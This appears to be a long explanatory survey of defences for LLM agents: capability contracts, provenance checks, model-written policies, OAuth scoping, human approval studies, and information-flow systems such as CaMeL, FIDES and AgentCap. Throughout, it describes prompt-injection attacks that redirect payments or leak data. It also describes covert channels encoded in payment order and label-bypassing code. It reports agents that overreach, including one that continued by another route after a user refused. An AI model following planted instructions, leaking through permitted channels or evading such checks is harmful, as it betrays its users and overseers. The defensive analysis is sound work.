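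The restrictions had little effect on ordinary work. On simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when writing Scala than when making ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to the structured results and the compiler's error messages. On 300 software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of about five problems. In these comparisons, the agent both writes code and has its capabilities checked, so a gain from writing code might hide a small loss from the checks. In the customer-service tests, the agents had to retry at most 8% of their programs, usually once or twice.

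To use TACIT, somebody has to describe each tool in Scala, on top of a shared library of about 1,000 lines. The user has to trust that library, the compiler and the software that runs the program. Capability tracking is still experimental in Scala, so a compiler flaw is a more realistic worry than with an older part of the language.

Odersky and colleagues list several things TACIT doesn't prevent. An agent can still get an answer wrong, as with the 490-euro payment, and a function passed to `map` can still leak secrets through its timing. If the agent's program starts an external command, the Scala compiler can't check what that command does. They advise allowing only specific safe commands and adding an operating-system sandbox where security is critical.

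A language can also restrict scripts without tracking capabilities in types. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes scripts written in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to files or the network. A script can reach the machine only through operations that the AWS software provides. The software checks each operation against a policy when the script calls it, so the policy can use the actual file name or amount. But if the software refuses a script's fifth operation, the first four have already happened, whereas a program that the Scala compiler rejects never runs.

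### Using several layers together

Strands Box and Grimlock's guard both need a lower layer to force the agent's traffic through their checks. The same arrangement would suit the invoice assistant. An operating-system sandbox could give its scripts the invoice folder and a single connection, to a gateway that holds the bank key and keeps the running total. If a script tried to post the invoices to a web address, the kernel would refuse the connection, so the gateway wouldn't need to inspect the text. The gateway would handle the payments, because the kernel can't distinguish one payment from another.

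The sandbox and the gateway only partly back each other up. A flaw in the gateway could release payments even if the sandbox worked. If the sandbox failed to start, as in GitLab's case, a script could send the invoices out, bypassing the gateway, though it still wouldn't have the bank key. The launcher can test for that failure before it hands over any invoices by trying to open a forbidden connection from inside the new sandbox. If the connection succeeds, the launcher stops.

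## Granting authority for one task and withdrawing it

The sandboxes and gateways described so far enforce rules written before the agent started. That suits the invoice assistant, because the user knows in advance which folder and which payees it needs. For many other tasks, what the agent needs becomes clear only as it works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. In the list, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent therefore needs to read more mail and post to Slack, which nobody could have known from the user's request. One of the recent emails contains planted text telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would require it to send email.

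In both cases the agent needs more authority because of something it read in an email. If the system refuses every request for more authority, the task stops as soon as the agent has read the list, and if it grants every request, the stranger gets the inbox. Developers can avoid these requests by giving the agent broad tools and credentials at the start. Surapani and colleagues think this is especially tempting with agents, because agents are valuable for their flexibility.

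Another approach is to set the limit before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents with a system called CapScope. Before any file contents or tool output are available, the host program checks a prediction of what the task will need and turns it into a ceiling for the whole task. Sub-agents get their authority from within that ceiling. Planted text can't raise the ceiling, but the ceiling has to cover everything the task may need at any point, so the agent can go on using a right long after the step that required it. *CreepScope* (2026) draws a general distinction between authorising each call and keeping to least privilege over the whole life of a grant.

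### Portico's task contracts

Portico, a system for coding agents from June 2026, gives each extra grant an end. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, starts from a written task contract, which Portico compiles into an initial set of capabilities, rules for granting more, conditions that end those grants, and prohibitions that override everything else. His main example is a repair that passes a timeout setting from one source file to another. Slightly simplified, the contract looks like this:

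```
at the start:    read and write src/api.py and its test file
                 run the tests for the API
on request:      read and write src/serialization.py
                 read its test file
until:           the tests pass, or the subgoal is complete,
                 or the current phase of work ends
never:           read notes/packaging.md
                 change requirements.txt
                 connect to any network host
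```

The agent then works through the repair:

| Step | What happens | Portico's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent tries to read the packaging notes | refuses |
| 2 | The agent asks for access to the serialization file | grants it and issues handles |
| 3 | The agent reads and edits the file through the handles | allows both |
| 4 | The tests pass | closes the grant and removes the handles |
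| 5 | The agent tries an old handle again | refuses |

A handle is a reference that Portico checks against its own records. It works only for one task, one grant, one file and certain operations. The model may still have the file's name after step 4, but the name alone doesn't open the file. Withdrawing the handle is like switching off a forwarder, except that an event named in the contract triggers it. The handle also disappears from the next list of tools the model receives.

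The model can't write its own grants. Its request at step 2 only selects a rule already in the contract, and if the model writes "subgoal complete", Portico only logs the sentence. A grant ends when Portico's own test run succeeds, the workflow software moves to the next phase, or an authenticated person withdraws it. Planted text could still make the agent ask for the serialization file during the repair, and Portico would grant the request because the contract allows it. An agent might also keep a grant by leaving the tests failing, in which case only one of the other two conditions would end it.

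To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Each completed the task in all 10 runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file from a closed grant, Portico refused all 10 times, and the other version allowed it all 10 times. In six scripted cases where the agent tried to write through an old handle, Portico blocked all six writes and the other version allowed them all. Six cases with a live model, covering files, the version-control tool Git and network connections, had the same results.

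These results follow almost directly from the design, since the second version has no way to refuse an old handle. Santos-Grueiro calls the scripted write test a conformance check and doesn't present the live cases as an estimate of how often attacks would succeed. The results show that the mechanism works as specified, but not how often an agent would misuse a grant it no longer needed.

Portico also depends on a correct contract. If the contract names the wrong file, Portico will grant access to that file. In most of the tests, the same contract both set the limits and defined a violation, so a count of zero violations means that Portico followed the contract. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write similar contracts.

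The other condition is complete mediation, meaning that every action has to pass through Portico. The guarantee doesn't cover a shell command or network path that bypasses it. A grant may also close after Portico approves a call but before the call takes effect. This couldn't happen in the test setup, which handled one request at a time, but a system that handles several at once has to check the handle again immediately before each call takes effect.

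Deployed agent products have had related faults. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, a July follow-up by Santos-Grueiro (2026), examined 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three such products. In 12 cases, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts it was based on had changed. He proposes that the service carrying out the action validate the approval and perform the action as one indivisible step. If the user withdrew approval for a 49-euro payment while the request was on its way, the payment service would then refuse it, even though an earlier check had passed.

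### IntentCap and the source of each field

Somebody has to write Portico's contract. IntentCap, from September 2026, assembles each grant from material that the agent's software already has. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, divide that material into four sources and let each one fill only certain fields:

| Source | What it may supply |
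|---|---|
| The user's request | the goal, the chosen files, the permitted destinations, approvals |
| Workflow instructions | the procedure to follow |
| Tool schemas, which describe a tool's inputs | the form of the call and which credentials it uses |
| Observed data, such as documents and tool results | values found during the work |

Suppose a user asks an agent to extract the tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and open one issue (an entry in a project's list of problems) in a repository the user names. One PDF contains a hidden instruction to open the issue in `attacker/repo`. A model proposes a lease, a short-lived grant, to open a single issue in that repository. An ordinary program then checks where each field of the lease came from. The text of the issue may come from the PDFs, but the repository name must be copied from the user's request. `attacker/repo` isn't in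 the request, so the program refuses the lease before the call runs.

The rule also covers mistakes. If the extraction script joins all the text into one string and the model reads a table heading as the repository name, the checker refuses that too.

Under the same rule, the planted paragraph on the invoice couldn't supply a new bank account, because only the user can name destinations. But the user usually hasn't stated the amount, so it has to come from the invoice, and a misread 490 would pass unless something else limited it. For Alice's to-do list, the rule is too strict. The user never mentioned Slack, so the agent would have to stop and get the user's authorisation before posting there.

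Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-related events from four existing test collections, and the checker accepted no unsafe ones. When they merged the four sources into one trusted context, the checker accepted 3,593 (94%) of 3,823 events it should have refused. When they merged only observed data with tool schemas, it accepted 1,662. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from keeping the sources separate. Doing so didn't block any of the 3,813 legitimate actions in a customer-service collection, all of which the leases covered.

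A replay tests the checker's decisions on recorded events. Zheng and colleagues left for later work both end-to-end attacks on a running agent and adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defense and adjusts to it. The labels are an obvious target because if the user pastes a supplier's letter into the chat, the supplier's words arrive in a message from the user. The prototype does not let doubtful text fill any field that confers authority, which is safe but will sometimes refuse what the user intended.

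### Policies written by a model

Progent lets a model write the rules and an ordinary program enforce them. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the program blocks any call that no rule allows. For the to-do list, the policy develops like this:

| What the agent has just done | Change the model proposes | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| received the user's request | allow a search for Alice's email | first policy |
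| read the to-do list | also allow reading the 20 latest emails, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack | expansion |
| looked up the user's Slack name | allow posts to that name only | narrowing |
| read the planted text | also allow sending email, if the text fools the model | expansion |

When the model proposes a policy change, an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, looks for any tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If there is none, the change is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval.

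The solver can't distinguish a useful expansion from a harmful one, since both allow more calls. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) critiqued an earlier version, warning that text planted in tool results might loosen the policy during an update. The solver now detects such a change, but the approver decides whether it goes through.

On the AgentDojo test set, Progent reduced the attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another set of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests to simulate a careless user, so the reduction came from the quality of the rules GPT-4o wrote and not from the guarantee about approval. Even when they left the first policy unchanged, which was written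 before the agent had read anything, the AgentDojo rate fell to 2.5%.

With manual review, the AgentDojo rate fell to 0%. That figure assumes a security-conscious reviewer who would reject a malicious address, so it tells us little about ordinary users. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent doesn't try to stop harm within the permissions a task needs. (The next section takes up such harm, and a comparison of Progent with another system, AgentCap.)

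### Permissions derived from a tool's structure

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) builds its rules from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already publish, instead of asking a model to write them. It works out which methods, or operations, each scope allows. The agent submits a plan of the methods it wants to call, and a solver finds the set of scopes that covers the plan with the lowest total weight, where a scope's weight is the number of methods it allows. MiniScope then asks the user to grant any of these scopes the agent doesn't yet have, checks each call, and keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

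Suppose the assistant needs to list suppliers and read invoices from an accounting service with these scopes:

| Scope | Methods it allows |
|---|---|
| `suppliers` | list suppliers, edit a supplier |
| `invoices` | read an invoice, delete an invoice |
| `reports` | list suppliers, read an invoice, read the budget |

No single scope is the narrowest for both methods. Choosing the narrowest for each separately gives `suppliers` and `invoices`, at a cost of four, but the solver chooses `reports`, which covers both methods at a cost of three. If `reports` also allowed reading the payroll, the two choices would cost the same. `suppliers` and `invoices` can damage records, while `reports` could then expose salaries, and counting methods doesn't settle which is worse. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues resolve such choices with their cost model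 and don't discuss whether the minimum is unique.

MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a task took. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, the models often chose broader scopes than necessary. On tasks involving several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 12% more methods than MiniScope's on average, and the choices of Qwen 3, an open model, allowed more than twice as many as MiniScope's. Commercial products also requested too much access. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 methods, including changing and deleting emails, although the read-only actions it advertised needed only 32.

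The agent writes the plan, so planted text can expand it. In one MiniScope example, an email tells the agent to reply and then delete the email. The new plan needs a broader scope, so the user gets a request for full access to Gmail, which may make the user suspicious. If the text instead changes the recipient of an email that the agent is already allowed to send, the user gets no request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) attributes this to the scopes, which, like `payments:write` earlier, specify a kind of operation but not its target. Progent's rules can restrict the recipient because they include arguments, but someone has to review the rules or trust the model that wrote them.

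### What a person's approval adds

Each of these systems needs a decision from outside the model at some point, and a person can often supply one. The user may know that a supplier really has changed banks, which no rule or schema records. An attacker can't press the approval button by planting text, although the text can influence what the user sees beside it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. Planted text gets the agent to put every invoice line in a file called `report.csv`, and the agent asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and the user can't tell from the request that the file contains the details they wanted to withhold.

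They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the approval screen showed:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
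| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers who saw more information clearly approved fewer unsafe requests. It is uncertain whether the sentence improves on the plain log, since the adjusted difference could be anything from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they knew that reviewing was their whole job. Somebody who sees an unsafe request once a month will probably be less alert.

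Careful review also takes time, and people find ways to avoid it. At the median times in the table, 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the fullest screen. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. That sample is small, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found a similar pattern in 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt said too little to judge. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

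Choosing "Always Allow" turns one hurried answer into lasting permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that this reduces fatigue but silently widens what the user trusts. Refusing requests may not be enough to restrict the agent either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

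Standing rules that users write in advance are one possible alternative to repeated prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such rules with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and a third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

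The group with rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action. Its 35 members had four rules each and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which deferred most decisions, and then they approved the actions when prompted. Of the group's 245 excessive actions, 148 (about 60%) went through, 133 of them with a person's approval. The study had no attacker, and some participants may have welcomed the extra actions, but an "ask" rule still protects users only to the extent that they refuse excessive actions when prompted.

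Approval is therefore more useful for a few specific decisions than as a general filter. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions that needed approval. In MiniScope's simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. At the upper end, users seem likely to approve requests out of habit.

### Narrow grants and unfinished tasks

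Portico's results put numbers on what narrow grants cost. Santos-Grueiro ran 37 coding tasks five times each, many of which needed files outside the initial set:

| Limits on the agent | Tasks completed | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Initial capabilities only | 21% | 100% |
| Initial capabilities and later grants | 87% | 100% |
| A fixed list of allowed tools and paths | 97% | 92% |

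An agent confined to its initial capabilities was safe mostly because it stopped. Granting it more capabilities later recovered most of the lost work. Compared with the fixed list, full Portico completed 19 fewer runs (161 instead of 180) and prevented about 15 runs from going outside the contract. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the agent would have done outside the contract. Reading an irrelevant note is harmless, but uploading a password file may do enough harm to outweigh the benefit of all 185 repairs.

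Withdrawing grants can keep an agent from finishing its task. In another set of 42 tests on real software projects, Portico completed 31, and a version that never revoked anything completed all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early or had no trusted way to reopen it, and in other cases the model didn't request the grant again. The invoice assistant could fail in the same way if its permission to pay the stationer ends with the first payment and the bank then returns the money because of a technical fault. Without a rule for a second attempt, the invoice would stay unpaid until the user noticed. The contract could name the bank's return notice as an event that reopens the grant, since the assistant's model can't produce that notice by writing text.

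It is hard to say which of the four systems strikes the best balance, because each was evaluated with different tests and measures of success. Surapani and colleagues complain that researchers have no agreed criteria, and want them to report false denials, the burden on users and delay alongside the attacks prevented. Until then, an operator can decide how tightly to restrict each field separately. A transfer to the wrong account may be impossible to reverse, so it makes sense to restrict the payee tightly, even if some payments must then wait for human approval. Reading one more invoice in a sandbox with no network connection is much less risky, and a prompt for each file would mainly teach the user to click "Always Allow".

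## Harm done through permitted actions

Suppose an operator has implemented every mechanism described so far. The invoice assistant runs in a sandbox, its requests reach the payment service with the right badge, and its grant for this batch of invoices is still open. The assistant can still pay the stationer 490 euros for a 49-euro invoice, because the payee is approved and the amount is within the limits.

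The request satisfied every rule it was checked against, but none of the rules specified that the user owed 49 euros. The service can't distinguish this payment from a correct one unless it gets the amount owed from a source other than the invoice and the model.

An agent can do other kinds of harm without exceeding its authority:

| Harm | Example | Permitted channel |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arguments | The assistant pays 490 euros instead of 49 | payment request |
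| Secrets sent to an allowed destination | It writes a competitor's prices in the reference line | payment to an approved supplier |
| Output that other software later trusts | It saves a script that runs later, outside the sandbox | file in the workspace |
| False or persuasive text | It tells the user that the stationer has changed banks | report to the user |
| Combined authority | It passes prices to a web helper, which publishes them | message to another agent |

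The hotel attacks that Shi and colleagues left out of their tests of Progent also do harm through a permitted action, since the user asked the agent to recommend a hotel.

### Output that takes effect later

A sandbox limits a program while it runs, but a file the program leaves behind can take effect afterwards. Codex blocks writes to the `.git` folder for this reason. Build settings and lists of packages to install carry the same risk, but a coding agent often has to change them to do its job.

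*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats such files as "effect-bearing" and requires authorisation for the exact change. The system also requires authorisation for the call itself, including its order and any repeats, because planted text might otherwise make an agent carry out an approved action twice. An agent may quote text, such as a line from an error log, in a comment. If a bot later reads the comment and can act on it, the system treats the quoted text as untrusted input again.

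In 400 coding runs, the agent completed 231 tasks safely, and Santos-Grueiro observed no action that got past the checks. The guarantee does not cover the quality of a change, so an authorised patch can still introduce a bug.

A user can also give planted text authority by acting on it. If the assistant repeats a planted claim that the stationer has changed banks, the user may type the new account number into the list of suppliers. The system then trusts the number because the user entered it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that checks on tool calls do nothing about a misleading summary.

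Two agents that exchange messages can together do things that neither could do alone. For example, the assistant could write prices to the shared notes file, and the web helper could read them and send them out to the network. Giving each agent its own badge and sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the agents are allowed to exchange these messages.

### What ten permitted payments can reveal

A permitted action carries information whenever the agent has a choice and an outsider can observe the result. If the agent can choose freely among *N* possibilities, the choice carries up to log₂ *N* bits.

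Suppose the stationer has sent ten invoices for ten different amounts. An ordinary program has fixed each amount from a purchase order, so the assistant decides only the order of the payments. There are 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders, which can encode log₂ 3,628,800, or about 21.8, bits. The assistant could use the order to reveal a competitor's price to the stationer, exact to the cent, for any price up to about 36,000 euros. The two would need a shared code, but planted text could supply one, and a short script could do the conversion.

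More freedom allows much larger leaks:

| What the assistant can choose for the ten payments | Information carried |
|---|---|
| The order | 21.8 bits |
| The order, and which payments to leave out | 23.2 bits |
| Each amount, from one cent to 500 euros | 156 bits |
| A 140-character reference line for each | 11,200 bits |

The last row counts eight bits per character. The operator can remove the reference line and have the payment service sort each batch by invoice number, with almost no loss to the user. Fixing the amounts is harder without purchase orders. Keeping secrets from an agent that doesn't need them also helps. An assistant that reads only the stationer's invoices can't reveal anyone else's prices, however many choices it has.

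### How CaMeL labels values

Some tasks require one agent to handle secrets, untrusted text and payments together. The main technical answer is to label data with its provenance and keep the labels attached as the agent uses the data. A check can then use an argument's origin as well as its value.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does this with two models and an interpreter. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the procedure:

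1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't read any invoice at this point.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. If the plan needs something from free text, the interpreter asks a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
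5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

For the stationer's invoice, the plan might look like this:

```
invoice = read_invoice("stationer-311")
amount  = ask_quarantined("What is the total?", invoice)
account = ask_quarantined("Which account should be paid?", invoice)
pay(account, amount)
```

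The paragraph planted in the invoice can't add a tool call, because the privileged model never reads it. But the quarantined model does, and it might return the attacker's account number. The interpreter labels that number as coming from the invoice, and a policy that accepts account numbers only from the user's list of suppliers blocks the payment.

CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", but they aren't capabilities in the sense used here. A label on an account number records where the number came from but doesn't let any program access the account.

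As with IntentCap, checking the source is less useful for the amount, since a wrong 490 and a correct 49 would both be labeled "invoice". One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted data. That rule would block the overpayment, but also every correct payment whose amount appears only on an invoice.

### What CaMeL costs and where it leaks

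Most evaluations of such systems use AgentDojo, which pairs each of its 97 user tasks with several attacks. Ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that the system completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

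A more recent test of the banking tasks found a higher cost. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 tasks, without attacks:

| Model | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

Banking is difficult for CaMeL because many of its tasks require the agent to act on the contents of a document. Banking also has only 16 tasks, so the margin of error is wide, about 27 percentage points either way for the runs with policies.

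When Garby and colleagues added attacks, CaMeL with its policies on blocked all of them in the runs that finished. With the policies off, attacks succeeded in only five of 622 checks, so the plan provided most of the protection in this test. In about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task.

With the policies off, a plan can still let an attacker choose which tools the agent uses. One task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and CaMeL wrote a loop that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained.

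The labels can also miss a flow of information. Garby and colleagues describe a leak of a kind known since the 1970s, shown here with a secret price:

```
below = True
above = True
if price > 1000:  below = False
if below:         above = False
if above:         send_email(outsider, "over 1,000")
```

If the price is 1,200, the third line sets `below` to false and labels it secret. The assignment on the fourth line doesn't run, so `above` stays true and keeps its public label, and the email goes out. If the price is 800, the fourth line sets `above` to false and no email goes out. Either way, the outsider learns whether the price is over 1,000. An attacker can't use planted text to write this plan directly, because the planner doesn't read that text, but a planner pursuing its own goals could write it.

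Garby and colleagues also found that an untrusted value became trusted when inserted into a piece of text. CaMeL retries failed plans in a loop that its labels don't cover. Each attempt reveals one bit, namely whether a policy blocked it, so repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret.

Nikolaou and colleagues' own system, CaMeLoT, addresses another limit, which is that CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, during the run. CaMeLoT converts the whole plan into a finite set of states. A model checker, which is a program that examines every path through those states, then tests rules about order, such as a rule that no payment may happen before somebody has confirmed the invoice. If the checker finds a path that breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of it and tries again before any tool has run. The conversion simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT can reject some safe plans.

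### How FIDES hides untrusted text

CaMeL requires a plan before the agent has read anything, which is awkward when the next step depends on what a document contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which lets the model choose one tool call at a time and keeps a label for the whole conversation as well as for each value.

If a tool returns untrusted text to a trusted conversation, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text, or use an isolated model to extract information from it into a new variable. It can also read the text, but the conversation then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions from then on.

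The other half of the label lists who may read the data. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both may read the result. Suppose the user and the stationer may read the stationer's invoice, and the user and a competitor may read the competitor's. Only the user may read text based on both invoices. If the assistant puts the competitor's price in the reference line of a payment to the stationer, the policy can block the payment because the stationer isn't allowed to read that price. A check on the payee and the amount would miss the leak.

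Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which concerns data that the agent passes directly to a tool. An observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order, including the order of payments. They decided against a stronger guarantee because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret.

FIDES can also make exceptions for answers that carry very little information. For example, an isolated model might read an email and answer only yes or no when asked whether the email requests a meeting. The policy can let that answer influence the next action, since text planted in the email can control only one bit. But planted text could still cause harm if a yes-or-no answer decides whether an invoice gets paid.

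In tests with GPT-4o, policies reduced the number of tasks that agents completed without an attack:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with label policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with label policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES recovered some of the work that the policies would otherwise have prevented, except in travel, where GPT-4o often used the variables badly. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, raised the travel figure to 68%. Both models are old, so a current one would probably lose less of this work.

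Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks against FIDES with policies on, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent without policies. AgentDojo's own count for FIDES was three. Costa and colleagues reviewed by hand the attacks scored as successful and excluded false alarms, attacks that only changed the agent's text, and actions that their policy allowed, such as sending certain Slack messages. Their count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but it leaves out harm done through permitted actions.

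Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in the company's Agent Framework in May. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes a coding assistant that can read both public and private projects. A stranger opens an issue in the public project asking the assistant to put private information in a comment. The assistant may read the private project and may write comments, so checking each permission separately would allow the leak. A label listing the permitted readers can stop it. Somebody has to assign those labels correctly, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats a forgotten label as trusted.

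### A payment that labels can't judge

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on a small programming language whose label rules they proved sound with a proof-checking program. Randori's plans can "endorse" untrusted data, which lets that data influence a payment. The planner must write the endorsement into the plan before reading any outside data, and a reviewer can find it there.

On the banking tasks, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, the attack succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Removing the endorsement blocked the attack, but Randori then also failed the task when the file had not been tampered with.

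Two attacks succeeded against CaMeL in its developers' tests, and one of them was this same case, which the developers had placed outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues regard it as a limit of the whole approach rather than a flaw in one design. The invoice assistant routinely meets this limit because its user wants a supplier's document to determine a payment. A label can show that the amount came from the document, but checking whether the amount is right requires the purchase order, the delivery or the user's memory.

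### AgentCap's tokens and source check

AgentCap combines a check on the source of arguments with short-lived tokens. Its developers, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, place it between the agent and its MCP tools. For each call, the agent declares a purpose from a fixed list, and a policy engine issues a signed token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. AgentCap hasn't sandboxed the agent for earlier misbehavior.
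2. The requested capability is in the catalog.
3. Protected arguments come from acceptable sources.
4. The policy permits the declared purpose for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds every capability that this one requires, in the same session.
7. The new capability wouldn't complete a forbidden combination, such as reading secrets and sending messages outside.

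Condition 4 ties the token to a use that the policy allows, but it doesn't prove that the purpose is genuine, because the model supplies the purpose. In the example banking policy, a token for `send_money` lasts 30 seconds and works once. A separate gateway checks the token's signature, expiry time, remaining number of calls and revocation status, and whether the agent, action and resource match the token.

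An agent can delegate a token to a sub-agent in the same session if the policy allows it. With *a* for the action, *r* for the resource, *b* for the remaining calls, *e* for the expiry time and *d* for the number of further handovers, the new token must satisfy

```
a' = a,   r' = r,   b' ≤ b,   e' ≤ e,   d' < d
```

The strict inequality for *d* means every chain of delegation must end. The gateway checks the whole chain back to the token the policy engine signed. Because the resource stays the same, the assistant couldn't turn a token for three payees into one for the stationer alone, although it could do so with the spending-limit wrapper.

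The source check requires someone to mark certain arguments as protected and to label the fields that tools return as trusted or untrusted. During the run, AgentCap records the source of each value and refuses a protected argument if its value appeared only in untrusted material. It would therefore refuse the account number in the planted paragraph. The same check could protect the list of approved payees, since a planted email couldn't supply the account number for a new entry.

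If the user's request names all three suppliers, planted text can still redirect a payment from one to another, because both names appear in a trusted source and so pass the check. The example policy checks the recipient of a payment but not the amount, so it would also allow the 490 euros.

The trust score creates a different risk, because planted text could block legitimate payments just by provoking a refused call. The score starts at 0.8. Each refused call multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal outcome raises it by 1% of the distance to 1. The example banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for a payment. If it ran with these default settings, one refused call would lower the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal outcomes before it could make a payment.

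### AgentCap's results

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another set of prompt-injection attacks. They compared each model with and without AgentCap:

| Test and model | Attack success rate | User's task completed under attack | Change in tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
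| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | −5.9 points |

On AgentDojo, AgentCap stopped most attacks with little loss of useful work. The loss was larger on InjecAgent. Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o fall into three groups. Some aimed only at the text of the agent's answer, which no policy on tool calls can protect. Others changed an argument that the policy didn't protect. In the rest, the attacker's value for a protected argument arrived through a field that nobody had labeled as untrusted. A more complete policy could prevent attacks in the last two groups.

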